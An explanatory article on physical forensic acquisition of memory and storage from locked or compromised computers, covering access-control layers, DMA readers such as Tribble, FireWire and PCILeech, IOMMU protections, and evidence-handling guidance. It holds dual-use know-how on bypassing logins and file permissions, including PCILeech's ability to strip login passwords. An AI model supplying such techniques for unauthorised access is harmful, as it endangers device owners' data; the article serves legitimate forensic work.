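# How physical forensic acquisition reads a computer whose software is locked or hostile

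## Software access control and the reading paths that avoid it

Forensic acquisition means copying a computer's memory or storage for later examination. Storage is the computer's drives, which keep their contents without power. Memory is the working chips, which hold running programs, open documents, network connections and often encryption keys, and lose them soon after the power goes off. An image is the file that holds the copied contents in address or sector order. Investigators long worked mainly from images of drives, but some malicious programs never write themselves to a drive. Carrier and Grand (2004), in *A hardware-based memory acquisition procedure for digital investigations*, give the Code Red and SQL Slammer worms as examples. Both lived only in memory, so an examiner who had only the drive might have found no trace of them.

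Examiners usually copy a computer's memory by running a program on it. Rzepka, Mader and colleagues (2026), in *I Guess it is Correct*, asked 31 practitioners how often they used each method, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The median was 6 for software tools and 1 for each of two hardware methods, reading memory through an attached device and restarting the machine before the contents of its memory chips fade. Software is convenient, but it depends on the host, meaning the computer under examination, its operating system and its firmware (code on a device or motherboard that runs before or beneath the operating system). A host may deny the examiner access, or allow access and return false data. In either case, the examiner's remaining options depend on how the computer refuses access.

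### How a computer refuses access

Ordinary memory chips and drives do not check whether a reader is authorised. Code, or hardware that code has configured, blocks unauthorised reads, and a modern computer has several layers of this protection.

The login screen is the most familiar form of software access control. A login program computes a value from the typed password and compares it with a stored value. If the two match, the program starts a session under the user's identity number. If they don't, it starts no session, so no program runs on that person's behalf.

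File permissions keep a file private through a check made by the kernel, the core of the operating system. The Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)* page describes this check. Each file has nine permission bits, three each for its owner, a group of users and everybody else. The three bits in each set control reading, writing and executing. When a program asks to open a file, the kernel compares the program's user number with the file's owner, picks the set of bits that applies, and returns "Permission denied" if the necessary bit is off. It makes a similar check on every directory in the file's path. The kernel skips these restrictions on reading for the superuser, root.

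Processor privilege levels are designed to stop a program from bypassing the kernel and commanding the drive itself. The x86 processors in most PCs and servers have four levels. Windows and Linux use two of them, running the kernel at the most privileged level and ordinary programs at the least privileged. At the lower level, the processor will not execute instructions that control devices or reconfigure memory. If a program tries one, the processor raises an exception and jumps to a kernel routine that handles it. To get data from the drive, a program has to make a system call, a controlled jump into the kernel, and rely on what the kernel returns. The processor enforces these limits, but system software set up the levels and the handler when the machine started.

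Memory has a separate barrier, address translation. The processor translates each address that a program uses (a program address, or "virtual" address in most technical writing) into a physical address, which the memory system uses to select a location in the memory chips. As the Linux kernel documentation's *Page Tables* describes, the kernel handles memory in pages, often of 4,096 bytes, and keeps a set of tables for each program that pairs its pages with page frames in physical memory. In the hexadecimal program address 0x00403A10, the last three digits, A10, give the position within the page, and 0x403 is the page number. If the tables pair page 0x403 with frame 0x7F2C1, the processor reads physical address 0x7F2C1A10. Another program can use the same program address and reach a different location, because it has different tables.

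Each table entry also contains permission bits. If there is no entry, or the bits forbid the access, the processor's memory management unit raises a page fault and the kernel takes over. Some page faults are normal, such as when the kernel has moved a page to the drive. If the program had no right to the page, the kernel sends the program a signal that usually terminates it. A textbook chapter on InformIT explains that the kernel creates and maintains the tables, while the memory management unit translates the addresses. Ordinarily, one program cannot read another's memory because the kernel has given it no address that maps to that memory.

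Several layers of an x86 machine lie below the kernel. *Leveraging Intel DCI for Memory Forensics* (Latzo, 2021) arranges the machine's layers by which other layers each one can read, building on a scheme from *A universal taxonomy and survey of forensic memory acquisition techniques* (Latzo, Palutke and Freiling, 2019). The kernel can read the memory of every application. A hypervisor, which runs several operating systems side by side on one machine, can read the memory of all their kernels and applications. Below the hypervisor is system management mode, a processor mode reserved for firmware. Devices are at the lowest level, where most acquisition tools use direct memory access (DMA), a device's ability to read or write main memory without the processor transferring the data.

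*UEFI Memory Forensics* (Segal, Cochavi Gorelik and colleagues, 2025) describes firmware as closer to a small operating system than to a few fixed instructions that start the machine. Firmware built to UEFI, the current standard for PCs and servers, initialises the hardware, loads drivers, opens network connections and writes to disk before the main operating system starts. Some of its services stay available afterwards. The code typically sits in flash chips on the motherboard, so malicious code planted there survives reinstalling the operating system or replacing the drive.

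### One file, requested two ways

Suppose a Linux laptop with an unencrypted drive holds a file, ledger.txt, whose permission bits let only its owner, Ana, read it. Ana has logged out, and an examiner is at the login screen.

The examiner first tries to read the file through the operating system. Without Ana's password, the login program won't start a session, so the examiner has no running program that can request the file. Suppose the laptop also has a guest account. The guest's file viewer makes a system call to open ledger.txt, and the kernel checks permissions along the file's path. It returns "Permission denied" at Ana's home directory if that directory is closed to other users, and otherwise at the file itself, so the viewer receives none of the ledger's contents.

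The examiner shuts the laptop down, removes the drive and attaches it to another computer. A computer reads a drive by requesting sectors, which are small numbered blocks of data. Each request contains a sector number and a length, but no field for a user. The examiner's computer copies the sectors in order into an image, and forensic software then reads the file system's records to find which sectors belong to ledger.txt. The image also contains Ana's nine permission bits, but they have no effect because the kernel that enforced them isn't running and the examiner is root on the second computer.

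The procedure is well known outside forensics. *Keys to Protecting Data with BitLocker Drive Encryption*, an article by Hynes for Windows Vista administrators, describes a common attack in which a thief installs a stolen computer's drive as the second drive in another machine, avoiding both the file permissions and the user passwords. Microsoft's *BitLocker overview* still lists moving a drive to a different device as a way data leaks. Microsoft's remedy is BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows. The second computer can still copy the encrypted sectors, but it can't read their contents without the key. Importantly for examiners, Hynes adds that BitLocker gives no protection while Windows is running, because it has already unlocked the volume.

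Reading memory from beneath the software works on the same principle but takes an extra step. A copy made by physical address mixes together the pages of every program, and the kernel may have moved some pages to the drive. Carrier and Grand note that the examiner must find the page tables, which kept programs apart on the live machine, and use them to reassemble each program's memory.

### Locked hosts and hostile hosts

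Ana's laptop is a locked host because its software works as designed and blocks access without a credential. A hostile host is a machine whose operating system or firmware may return false data or obstruct the examiner. An intruder may have altered it, or the owner may have prepared it in case of a forensic examination.

If Ana hands over the password to her locked laptop, the examiner can open the ledger and has no particular reason to doubt what appears on the screen. On a hostile host, even the root password helps very little, because the examiner can't trust what the machine displays or returns. Segal and colleagues list several ways its output can be compromised. Malicious code in the kernel can clean up regions of memory before a tool copies them, or intercept the functions the tool calls and supply forged contents. Routine procedures can also alert malware. Windows notifies running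 processes before it saves memory to disk for hibernation, which gives malware time to erase its traces, and taking a snapshot of a virtual machine may alert software inside it.

A machine can of course be both locked and hostile, and from the login screen the examiner may have no way to tell.

### The case against software acquisition

Software tools fail on locked and hostile hosts for different reasons. On a locked host, the tool usually can't start because copying all of memory requires administrator rights. One practitioner who answered Rzepka and colleagues gave the lack of these rights as a reason for not acquiring memory at all. On a hostile host, the tool may finish and produce an untrustworthy image. Carrier and Grand made the classic argument for this.

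Carrier and Grand acknowledge that a responder can bring trusted programs on a CD, but those programs still need the suspect kernel. The kernel schedules each program and controls the flow of data to the copy's destination, so a modified kernel can substitute false contents at either end. Carrier and Grand reject repairing the kernel first by overwriting the relevant parts with trusted code, because a compromised kernel may block the repair and the responder cannot determine whether the result can be trusted.

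Carrier and Grand's other objection applies even when the computer's software is trustworthy. The acquisition tool needs memory to run, so starting it overwrites some of the data the examiner wants to collect. To make room for the tool, the kernel may also move other pages to disk, overwriting the remains of deleted data. Carrier and Grand compare this to installing disk-copying software on a suspect's hard disk before copying it.

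The objection about overwriting is a matter of degree. A small tool on a server with hundreds of gigabytes of memory displaces a tiny fraction of the contents, and an incident responder who needs a list of running processes in the next ten minutes can reasonably accept that, although nobody can say afterwards what was in the displaced pages. Improving the tool can't remove the objection about the kernel, because any tool that runs under the kernel depends on it. This is no reason to distrust software on a host that is known to be sound, but on a hostile host, a clean result from a software tool is weak evidence that the machine is clean.

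Moving the tool to a lower layer helps only if that layer has not been compromised. Carrier and Grand treated virtual machine software as trusted, which is reasonable if the intruder is confined to the virtual machine. Segal and colleagues consider no software-based or virtualization-based method inherently trustworthy if the operating system, hypervisor or firmware is compromised. *Bringing Forensic Readiness to Modern Computer Firmware* (2025) presents a tool that copies memory from within the firmware, out of the operating system's reach. The owner must build the tool into the firmware before it is needed, and in tests on an emulated machine the firmware still overwrote small parts of memory.

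### Three conditions for a successful reading

If the software cannot be trusted or won't open, the examiner has to read through something else. For that to work, three things must hold at once:

1. There is a path to the data that the host's code does not control.
2. The content is unencrypted, or the examiner can obtain the key.
3. The data still exists when the examiner reads it.

The example was easy because Ana's ledger met all three. Often, meeting one makes another harder to meet. Shutting the laptop down gave the examiner direct access to the drive but destroyed the contents of memory. Had the drive been encrypted, the shutdown would also have lost the unlocked state that Hynes describes, and perhaps the only accessible copy of the key. Memory may be unreadable too, since some processors encrypt what they write to their memory chips.

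Many acquisitions fail because data is lost before the examiner arrives. Respondents told Rzepka and colleagues about systems that someone had already rebooted, including one that an administrator had "cleaned" and restarted several times. One respondent described ransomware that uses almost all the computing time while it encrypts, then effectively destroys itself and its keys, sometimes within a few minutes.

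People most often take the path condition for granted, but software can now restrict even a path that runs below the operating system. In 2004, such paths were mostly outside its control. Carrier and Grand designed an expansion card that would copy memory by DMA, and they believed that an attacker might see the card but could not disable it or change its behaviour. Many machines now have an IOMMU, a hardware unit that software configures to translate and restrict the memory addresses a device may reach. Segal and colleagues judge that such protections have largely closed the DMA route.

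Other methods also depend on settings. Latzo read memory through a debugging interface on Intel machines that needs no software on the target and halts the processor while it works. Hidden firmware settings control the interface, which should be off by default. On his test machine, he had to connect a Raspberry Pi to the chip that holds the firmware, change the settings and write them back, and he concluded that the method does not suit on-site investigations. Another method is to restart a machine and read what remains in its memory chips. Rzepka and colleagues recommend considering this only if the Memory Overwrite Request bit is off, because that bit makes the firmware erase memory at the next start.

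An attacker can also change the firmware itself. Carrier and Grand approved of the firmware in Sun's servers, which could copy memory to disk on command, because it ran from read-only memory that an attacker could not modify. They excepted machines that kept it in rewritable flash. Firmware is now normally stored in flash, and Segal and colleagues cite MoonBounce, malicious code in a motherboard's flash chip that redirected the startup process. An examiner can still read the sectors of such a machine's drive by removing it, but the host again controls any acquisition path that relies on the firmware or its settings.

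## Deciding what to capture first

Before touching a machine, an examiner must check whether it is running, whether its drive or memory is encrypted, and which ports and slots are accessible. They must also decide whether to disconnect it from the network and whether to cut the power. Cutting the power permanently destroys the contents of memory, and changing one firmware setting can make an encrypted drive permanently unreadable.

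*Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) advises system administrators on these choices. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it as RFC 3227 and has not replaced it. In 2006 NIST, the US standards institute, published SP 800-86, a guide to forensics for organisations handling security incidents. The newest guidance comes from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), whose specialists write its documents by consensus. Its *Best Practices for Computer Forensic Acquisition* reached version 2.1 in August 2025, but that revision only corrected the formatting of a 2023 text. SWGDE also released a draft of version 2.0 of *Best Practices for Digital Evidence Collection* for comment in June 2025, and lists the final version under November 2025. The SWGDE documents are the better starting point for current practice, but the two older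 guides cover in more detail what a hostile host can do.

### The state of the machine

A computer in standby looks switched off, but its memory still has power, so SWGDE advises treating it as a running system. A computer that is fully off should stay off, because turning it on lets the operating system write to the drive, possibly over the remains of deleted files, and runs startup scripts that an attacker may have altered to destroy evidence. The examiner would gain very little by turning it on, since the contents of memory from the previous session are already lost.

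If the machine is running, NIST recommends recording what is on the screen before touching anything. An owner can remap Ctrl, Alt and Del so that pressing them wipes the hard drive. To avoid using the keyboard, NIST suggests running scripts from a second computer connected by a network cable, which works only if the running machine accepts the connection.

Encryption makes a running machine much more valuable. While the drive is unlocked, an examiner with access can copy files in readable form or export the key, and SWGDE warns that this may be the only opportunity to get the data. If the machine is switched off and there is no recovery key, the data may be lost permanently. Recovery keys are sometimes stored on removable media, with a cloud provider or in an employer's management system, so it helps to ask about them before deciding whether to switch the machine off. An examiner often can't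 tell from a login screen whether the drive is encrypted. It is safer to assume that it is and perhaps lose some time than to risk losing everything on the drive.

Many computers also have a TPM (Trusted Platform Module), a chip that stores keys and releases them only under set conditions. It can tie an encrypted drive to its original computer, so SWGDE tells examiners to check for one before removing the drive. SWGDE also warns against casually changing Secure Boot, the firmware's check that startup software carries a trusted signature. If the machine uses BitLocker, the change may erase the stored keys, and without the recovery key the data may be permanently lost.

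A device that reads encrypted memory chips directly gets only scrambled data, so the examiner should identify the processor and check whether it supports memory encryption before giving up a running system to read the chips.

The examiner can inspect the ports and slots without risking the contents of memory, but using them can cause a crash. An external port that carries PCI Express, the connection used by expansion cards, may accept a device that reads memory by DMA. A free slot inside the case may do the same, but many slots do not support adding a card while the machine is running, and if the machine crashes, the contents of memory are lost. The examiner also notes whether the memory modules and the drive are removable or soldered to the motherboard.

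When several methods are available, *Bringing Forensic Readiness to Modern Computer Firmware* recommends copying memory from the lowest possible layer, beneath the operating system, for the most authentic result, citing the 2019 taxonomy by Latzo and colleagues. The examiner checks which layer each method would run at and whether an intruder could control that layer. But on a sound machine with an administrator at the keyboard, a software tool may be a better choice than a hardware method that risks a crash.

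### Cutting the network

Disconnecting a machine from the network stops an intruder from deleting files remotely or sending new commands. It also breaks the live connections, which may be the best evidence of who was controlling the machine, and cuts off any open network storage. Logs elsewhere may show that a connection existed, but the examiner can't restore it.

Brezinski and Killalea tell administrators to cut off outside ways of altering the system before collecting evidence. They also warn that disconnecting it from the network can trigger "deadman switches", programs that wipe evidence when they detect that they are offline. Blocking traffic at a firewall can also trigger them.

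The 2018 version of SWGDE's collection guide suggested isolating the network traffic of the whole scene. The 2025 draft drops this and mentions isolation, where applicable, together with stopping destructive activity. This narrower advice suits a suspected intrusion better, because the examiner can first record the traffic from a network switch, without running anything on the host. If somebody may be able to wipe a machine remotely, and its connections hardly matter to the case, the examiner should disconnect it from the network at once.

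### Cutting the power

An examiner who decides to turn a machine off can shut it down normally or pull the power cord. Both erase memory within seconds or minutes, depending on the chips and their temperature, but they affect the drive differently.

NIST explains that a normal shutdown closes open files cleanly, deletes temporary files and may clear the swap file, which holds pages the kernel has moved out of memory. It can also prompt malicious programs to remove their traces. Pulling the power cord preserves the temporary and swap files but may corrupt open files. NIST specifies unplugging the cord from the back of the computer, because a cord pulled from the wall may leave the machine running on a backup battery. A laptop's battery has to come out too.

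Brezinski and Killalea advise against shutting down the computer before evidence collection is complete. SWGDE makes an exception if the examiner sees destructive activity happening, and advises pulling the plug. This loses the contents of memory but saves what remains on the drive, which is usually worthwhile when a program is erasing files. The decision is harder when ransomware is encrypting files, because cutting the power saves those it has not reached but may destroy the only copy of the key to the others. If the drive itself is encrypted, cutting the power may preserve data that nobody can unlock.

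### The order of volatility

The order of volatility is the rule that an examiner should collect first whatever will disappear soonest. The guides apply it differently:

| Guide | Recommended order, from first to last |
|---|---|
| Brezinski and Killalea | Processor registers and cache; routing and process tables, kernel statistics and memory; temporary file systems; disk; remote logs; physical configuration and network layout; archival media |
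| NIST (volatile data only) | Network connections; login sessions; memory; running processes; open files; network configuration; system time |
| SWGDE | Running processes; network connections; memory; system settings; encryption keys; application data; storage |

Examiners normally capture memory before storage because memory is lost sooner and may contain the key needed to read the drive. If they instead start by copying a large drive through the running system, the copy can take hours, and during that time the operating system overwrites parts of memory with the data being copied.

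The guides differ on what to capture just before memory. NIST puts network connections and login sessions first, because connections time out and users log off. SWGDE starts with running processes and allows memory to be captured last on systems where copying it may cause instability. Capturing processes before memory is sensible on a host the examiner trusts, since listing them takes seconds and the list survives if the memory copy then crashes the machine.

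There is much less reason to collect those lists on a hostile host, because they come from the suspect kernel, and collecting them changes memory and may alert the intruder. An examiner who can read memory through hardware can skip them and copy memory at once, because the image will contain the kernel's own records of processes and connections. Registers and cache, the small stores inside the processor, come first in Brezinski and Killalea's list, but examiners can rarely capture them in their original state because any collection program uses them as it runs.

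Factors other than volatility also affect the order. If a power failure or other interruption is likely, SWGDE suggests collecting selected data in order of its importance to the investigation. Physical traces may also need to come first. If it matters who used a keyboard, somebody has to take fingerprints or DNA from it before the examiner starts typing.

### Equipment installed before an incident

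Many of these choices are easier if the owner prepared for them. *Bringing Forensic Readiness to Modern Computer Firmware* quotes the international standard ISO/IEC 27043, which defines forensic readiness as being prepared for an investigation before an incident occurs. Carrier and Grand's memory-copying card is an example, because the owner has to install it while the machine is still trusted. The firmware tool presented in *Bringing Forensic Readiness* is another.

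To use the firmware tool, a responder restarts the machine into a command prompt inside the firmware. The tool then sends memory page by page over the network to the examiner's computer, without using the local drive. The restart stops the suspect operating system before copying begins, so its programs can no longer alter the data. On the single virtual machine tested, the image differed from a copy taken before the restart by 29.7 MiB out of 2 GiB, or about 1.4 per cent. The restart caused most of the change, and the altered regions lay near the top and bottom of memory. Physical machines may lay out their memory differently.

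Restarting the computer to capture its memory fails if the firmware erases that memory during startup. An owner who controls the firmware can leave out this protection or apply it only to normal restarts, using a special hardware device to signal that an analyst is present. The tool also needs a working network connection, so a responder who has isolated the machine must connect it to the examiner's computer over a private link.

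Equipment brought afterwards can use only the connections and software the machine allows. An IOMMU may block a DMA device, and a forensic operating system on a USB drive may fail the Secure Boot check. But nobody has to equip every computer in advance, and an intruder can't study or disable the device before it arrives.

Some preparation takes little effort. NIST recommends sending copies of logs to a central server, where an intruder on the original machine can't easily alter them, and deciding in advance when volatile data is worth preserving. Brezinski and Killalea advise keeping a tested set of tools on read-only media for each operating system in use. Storing recovery keys away from the machines they unlock probably helps an examiner facing an encrypted drive more than any of these steps does.

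### Authority and custody

An examiner who has the hardware may still lack permission to read everything on it. SWGDE tells collectors to review the legal authority for the search, which determines what items they may take and may rule out copying a whole drive. Brezinski and Killalea add that collectors should respect privacy rules and have their organisation's backing. The examiner then keeps a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held the evidence. For each transfer, SWGDE requires at least the item's unique identification, the names of the giver and receiver, the date and time, and the purpose. Brezinski and Killalea also want a record of how people stored the evidence. They want notes on every action and on the difference between the computer's clock and standard time, because the examiner may have to explain them in court years later.

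### A locked laptop that is running

Suppose Ana's laptop is on but locked, and this time its drive may be encrypted. Restarting might get past a password-protected screen saver, as NIST notes, but it would erase memory and could leave the drive locked. The examiner photographs the screen, connects the charger and keeps the laptop running. A remote wipe is a greater danger here than a lost connection, so the examiner also blocks the laptop's wireless access, for example by switching off the access point.

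Next, the examiner asks Ana for the password and checks whether her employer or a cloud provider holds a recovery key, which puts nothing on the machine at risk. With the password, the examiner can copy memory and then the unlocked drive. A recovery key alone lets the examiner read the drive after switching the computer off, but the contents of memory would be lost, which may be acceptable if the case concerns only the ledger. If the examiner can get neither, they try a memory-reading device on an external port. They leave until last cutting the power and reading the memory chips before their contents fade, because a failed attempt may leave nothing else to try.

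### A server suspected of a kernel compromise

When an administrator suspects that an intruder has altered a server's kernel, the examiner leaves the server connected to the network at first and records its traffic from the switch. If the owner has installed a card or firmware tool that copies memory, and it shows no sign of tampering, the examiner uses it before running anything on the server.

If the examiner has no such equipment and the server has no port that accepts a DMA device while it runs, the remaining option is to run a software tool from trusted read-only media and send the memory image to another computer. The tool still depends on the suspect kernel, so the image can't prove that the server is uncompromised, but it may contain evidence of a compromise. For example, if the switch recorded a connection that was open during the copy and the image contains no trace of it, something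 on the server may be hiding it.

After copying the memory, the examiner pulls every power cord, because a normal shutdown could trigger a clean-up, and then uses another machine to copy the drives. If someone starts deleting data before then, the examiner cuts the power immediately. Taking down a server that hundreds of people use is also a business decision, and NIST recommends naming in advance who has the authority to make imaging decisions.

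### A machine that is already off

The examiner first checks that the machine isn't in standby, then disconnects the power and network cables so that nothing can wake it. Unless the machine lost power only moments ago, the contents of its memory are gone and the drive is the main source of evidence.

If the drive is removable and there is no sign of a TPM or encryption, the examiner takes it out and copies it through a write blocker, a device that passes read commands and stops commands that would change data. If a TPM may hold the key, the examiner leaves the drive in place and the firmware settings unchanged, and looks for a recovery key first. If the drive is soldered in, the examiner may have to turn the machine on and start a forensic operating system from a USB drive. SWGDE notes that the keys for choosing a startup device vary by manufacturer, so the examiner should look them up beforehand.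 Pressing the wrong one could start the machine's own operating system, which would write to the drive.

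## Copying memory through direct memory access

An examiner can copy the memory of a running computer by direct memory access (DMA), which network adapters and fast drives normally use to transfer data. An attached device requests the memory block by block, starting at physical address 0, and the examiner saves the replies as an image. The copying program runs on the device or on the examiner's computer, so it needs neither a login nor the kernel of the computer being copied.

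PCs had little defence against this in the 2000s, but many newer ones use an IOMMU to restrict what a device can read.

### How a device requests a block of memory

Most devices inside current PCs and servers connect through PCI Express (PCIe). Each device has its own link to the rest of the machine, sometimes through a switch that forwards packets. The links meet at the root complex, the hardware that joins them to the processor and memory. Nocker (2024), in *Bytes on the Loose*, a master's thesis on DMA in forensics, describes how a device reads memory. Suppose an examiner's reader needs the page at physical address 0x7F2C1000:

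1. The reader sends a memory read request. This packet contains the starting address, the length and the sending device's number on the bus, but no field for a user or password.
2. The root complex receives the request.
3. The root complex fetches the contents of that address from memory.
4. The root complex returns the data in one or more completion packets, and the reader stores it.

The processor runs no code for the request and is not notified of it. In normal use, a driver in the host's kernel writes the address of a buffer into the device's control registers, and the device transfers data to or from that buffer. But nothing in the packets restricts the device to that buffer. *Thunderhammer* (2025), a study of attacks on memory through PCIe and Thunderbolt, notes that a malicious device can potentially reach all of physical memory, even if it was meant to use only certain regions. A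 forensic reader works the same way, and the examiner's program supplies the addresses.

Before the device can make its first memory request, the host's firmware or operating system has to discover it and give it a place on the bus. According to Nocker, getting this connection is a crucial step in most DMA techniques. Whether a running machine will accept a new card depends on its hardware, firmware and operating system.

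### The Tribble card

Carrier and Grand built a prototype of their memory-copying card in 2003 and named it Tribble. Their requirements, based on a NIST specification for disk-imaging tools, were that a memory tool should read everything, write nothing to the source, follow a documented procedure and log any location it can't read. They also recommended halting the computer during the copy and calculating a hash, a short value that changes if the data changes.

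They designed the card for PCI, the predecessor of PCIe, in which devices share one set of wires. The full design works in this order:

1. When the computer starts, the card tests itself, keeps its connection to the PCI bus disabled and waits.
2. Someone presses a switch on the back of the card. The card prepares an external storage device, connects to the bus and, if possible, halts the processor.
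3. The card logs the start of the copy and reads memory in fixed-size blocks from physical address 0. It copies each block into its own memory by DMA, writes it to the external storage and adds it to the hash calculation.
4. If a block is protected or a read fails, the card writes zeros in its place and logs the location. Everything after the gap therefore keeps its correct position in the image.
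5. After the last block, the card records the hash and the finishing time, disconnects from the bus and lets the processor resume.

The card's own program would sit in read-only memory, so that an intruder on the host could not change it.

The prototype implemented only part of this design. It had no working start switch, so the researchers began each copy by loading code onto the card from a laptop. It also had no external storage and sent its output over a serial cable to a screen. Its connection to the PCI bus was active from power-up, so the card was visible to the host even when idle. Carrier and Grand deferred the question of whether the card could halt the computer without ill effects.

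They tested the prototype in a Gateway desktop with a 1 GHz Pentium III processor, 256 MB of memory and Windows 2000. They compared it with dd, a common copying program that read physical memory through the Windows kernel. They read many 4,096-byte pages with both tools, and every pair matched, though many of the pages contained only zeros. They then used a debugger to write known values at two physical addresses, and both tools found them. To check whether reading changed the data, they read a known value twice in a row and got the same result each time. They acknowledged that this could not rule out changes elsewhere in memory.

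Their last test was to copy all of memory with dd and then with Tribble. Before starting, they typed "TRIBBLE WAS HERE, DECEMBER 12, 2003" into Notepad, and the text appeared in both outputs. They compared parts of the outputs by hand and found that many pages matched, some had moved and others were new. The serial cable carried only 115,200 bits per second, and the card sent three characters for each byte because it sent both hexadecimal digits and text. Copying 256 MB this way would take more than 15 hours, and Windows kept running and changing its memory during the copy.

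The computer also froze whenever the card tried to read location 0xB6000, which lies in a region that PCs reserve for video memory and firmware, from 0xA0000 to 0xFFFFF. Carrier and Grand avoided the freeze by skipping the 128 KiB from 0xA0000 to 0xC0000, but did not establish what caused it. A physical address can lead to a device's registers or internal storage instead of the main memory chips, so a card that reads every address in order will eventually send requests to hardware that may not handle them properly.

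The tests are good evidence that a card can read correct values by DMA without the host's help. They are much weaker evidence that the whole procedure works, because nobody had yet halted the processor or saved a complete image to storage. For a cleaner test, Carrier and Grand proposed installing the card in a computer with no operating system, copying the memory twice and comparing the results.

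### FireWire

Tribble had to be installed in the computer before the incident. With FireWire, a connection for video cameras and external drives, an examiner could copy the memory afterwards using a laptop and a cable. Nocker traces academic interest in the method to presentations by Dornseif in 2004 and 2005, which included an attack from an iPod.

Witherden (2010), in *Memory Forensics over the IEEE 1394 Interface*, explains why connecting a FireWire cable was enough to copy a computer's memory. The target computer's FireWire controller can treat a request from another device as a request for main memory, fetch the data by DMA, and reply without help from the operating system. The operating system decides which attached devices get this access, and the common systems of the time generally gave it to devices that identified themselves as storage.

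If a laptop had no FireWire port, the examiner could often add one by inserting a card into its PC Card or ExpressCard slot. Windows, Mac OS X and Linux configured these cards automatically, even on a locked machine.

Witherden measured the reading speed of seven FireWire controllers. They delivered between 20.2 and 36.8 MiB per second with several requests in progress at once, compared with 8.2 to 15.5 MiB per second with one request at a time. At the faster rates, copying 4 GiB of memory takes about two to three and a half minutes.

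FireWire copying was usually limited to the first 4 GiB of memory. The FireWire standard has an optional register that extends access to higher addresses, but few controllers included it, and Witherden knew of no operating system that used it. On a current laptop with 32 GiB, an examiner who copies only the first 4 GiB misses seven-eighths of the memory. Nocker also reports that FireWire copying sometimes crashed the target. FireWire is now rare on new computers, though Nocker thinks it probably survives in industrial control systems.

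### Thunderbolt and FPGA readers

Thunderbolt carries PCIe outside the case, usually through a USB-C socket on current machines. A device in a Thunderbolt port can therefore send the same memory read requests as an internal card, and an examiner can plug it in while the computer is running. An ordinary USB device can't send these requests because it doesn't perform DMA itself.

Most current forensic readers use an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure. The examiner's computer controls the reader through a separate cable and saves the data it sends back. PCILeech, a free program for this purpose, dates from 2016. Its developer, Ulf Frisk, first used a board that could directly read only 4 GB. *PCILeech*, the project's page, states that FPGA readers can reach all of memory without placing any code on the target.

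PCILeech can also write to the target's memory, for example to remove the login password requirement or run code in the kernel. Nocker describes HyperLeech, a research tool that uses PCILeech to insert a small hypervisor beneath a running Linux system, so that an analyst can study the system much as they would a virtual machine. Such methods may give an examiner more access than copying memory would, but they change the evidence. An examiner who needs a faithful image should only read the memory.

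Invalid memory reads, which froze the Gateway desktop, are still a problem. ufrisk warns that they may freeze the target, and PCILeech can look for a map of valid addresses in the target's Windows registry to avoid them. The map helps when a locked host works as designed, but an intruder could have altered it on a hostile host, so the examiner would be relying on the suspect system for the list of addresses to copy.

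Many server slots don't accept a card while the machine is running. In *Hardware-Based Methods for Memory Acquisition*, van Leenen (2021) worked with the Netherlands Forensic Institute on servers whose hosting companies refuse to cooperate with investigators. He developed a technique that copies memory through a newly inserted PCIe device without restarting the server. This could preserve evidence that a restart would destroy, if the server has a suitable slot.

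Some servers already contain a device that can copy memory, the baseboard management controller. This small separate computer on the motherboard lets administrators monitor and restart the server remotely. Nocker describes BMCLeech, which turns the controller into a memory reader that an examiner can operate over the network. In its developers' tests, its memory images were as consistent as those from LiME, a software tool for Linux. The owner has to install BMCLeech in advance on a compatible controller, and it works only with IOMMU protection disabled.

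### Time needed for a copy

ufrisk lists reading speeds for each supported device. The figures are his own, and some are for products whose makers sponsor the project. They also don't entirely agree. The list gives at least 190 MB per second for every FPGA reader, while the accompanying text says these readers reach about 150 MB per second on Windows and 90 on Linux. The operating system here is the one on the examiner's computer.

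A memory of 64 GiB, typical of a workstation, holds about 68,700 MB. At 190 MB per second, copying it takes about 362 seconds, or six minutes. A server with 1 TiB has 16 times as much memory and takes 16 times as long. The same calculation for the other rates gives:

| Reader | Listed rate | 64 GiB | 1 TiB |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Modified HP management controller | 1 MB/s | 19 hours | 12.7 days |
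| FPGA reader, examiner's computer on Linux | 90 MB/s | 13 minutes | 3 hours 24 minutes |
| FPGA reader, examiner's computer on Windows | 150 MB/s | 8 minutes | 2 hours 2 minutes |
| FPGA reader over USB-C | 190 MB/s | 6 minutes | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| FPGA reader over Thunderbolt 3 | 1,000 MB/s | 69 seconds | 18 minutes |

These times assume that the reader sustains its listed rate and that the examiner's drive can keep up. Witherden found that pausing to write each block to disk could halve the speed of a FireWire copy. Unless something halts the processor, the host keeps changing its memory during the copy, so a slow copy mixes data from different moments. Any of the FPGA readers can copy a workstation's memory fairly quickly. For a server with 1 TiB, the choice of reader matters a great deal, and a management controller copying at 1 MB per second is practical only for selected regions.

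### What the IOMMU does

The IOMMU sits between devices and main memory and checks each DMA request. It works much like the memory management unit that keeps programs out of each other's memory. A device's request contains a device address instead of a physical one, and the IOMMU uses tables to find the corresponding physical address.

According to Nocker, a request on an Intel machine identifies the device by its bus, device and function numbers. The bus number selects one of 256 entries in a root table, which points to a context table. The device and function numbers together select one of 256 entries in that table, which points to the device's page tables. Like a program's page tables, these map pages to frames in physical memory. If they have no entry for the requested address, the IOMMU blocks the request.

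Suppose the kernel has given a network adapter one page as a buffer, mapping device page 0x10 to physical frame 0x5A003. When the adapter requests address 0x10A10, it receives the data at physical address 0x5A003A10. If it requests 0x7F2C1A10, the IOMMU looks for device page 0x7F2C1, finds no entry and blocks the request. The adapter can't reach physical frame 0x7F2C1 unless the kernel adds an entry that maps a device page to it.

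*GPUBreach* (2026) studies attacks that start from a graphics processor. It reports that a compromised graphics processor can reach all of the main processor's memory unless an IOMMU limits it to the memory assigned to the graphics driver.

The tables sit in main memory, and the IOMMU keeps recently used entries in its own caches. The operating system fills in the tables once it is running. *IOMMU Support for Virtual-Address Remote DMA in an ARMv8 environment* (2025) describes the process on Linux, where a well-behaved driver has the kernel map a region of memory for the device before a transfer and remove the mapping afterward.

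An IOMMU can therefore stop an examiner on a locked host. The kernel has created no mapping that gives the examiner's reader access to all of memory, and without a login the examiner can't make the kernel create one. The PCIe connection is still there, but the host's software controls which memory the reader can reach through it. On a hostile host, an intruder who controls the kernel can also control the IOMMU's tables, and could direct the reader to false contents.

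On Intel machines, the firmware can also set aside a region of memory and lock it against all DMA, including requests that the IOMMU would allow. A DMA copy of the memory will then be missing that region, even if the owner cooperates fully.

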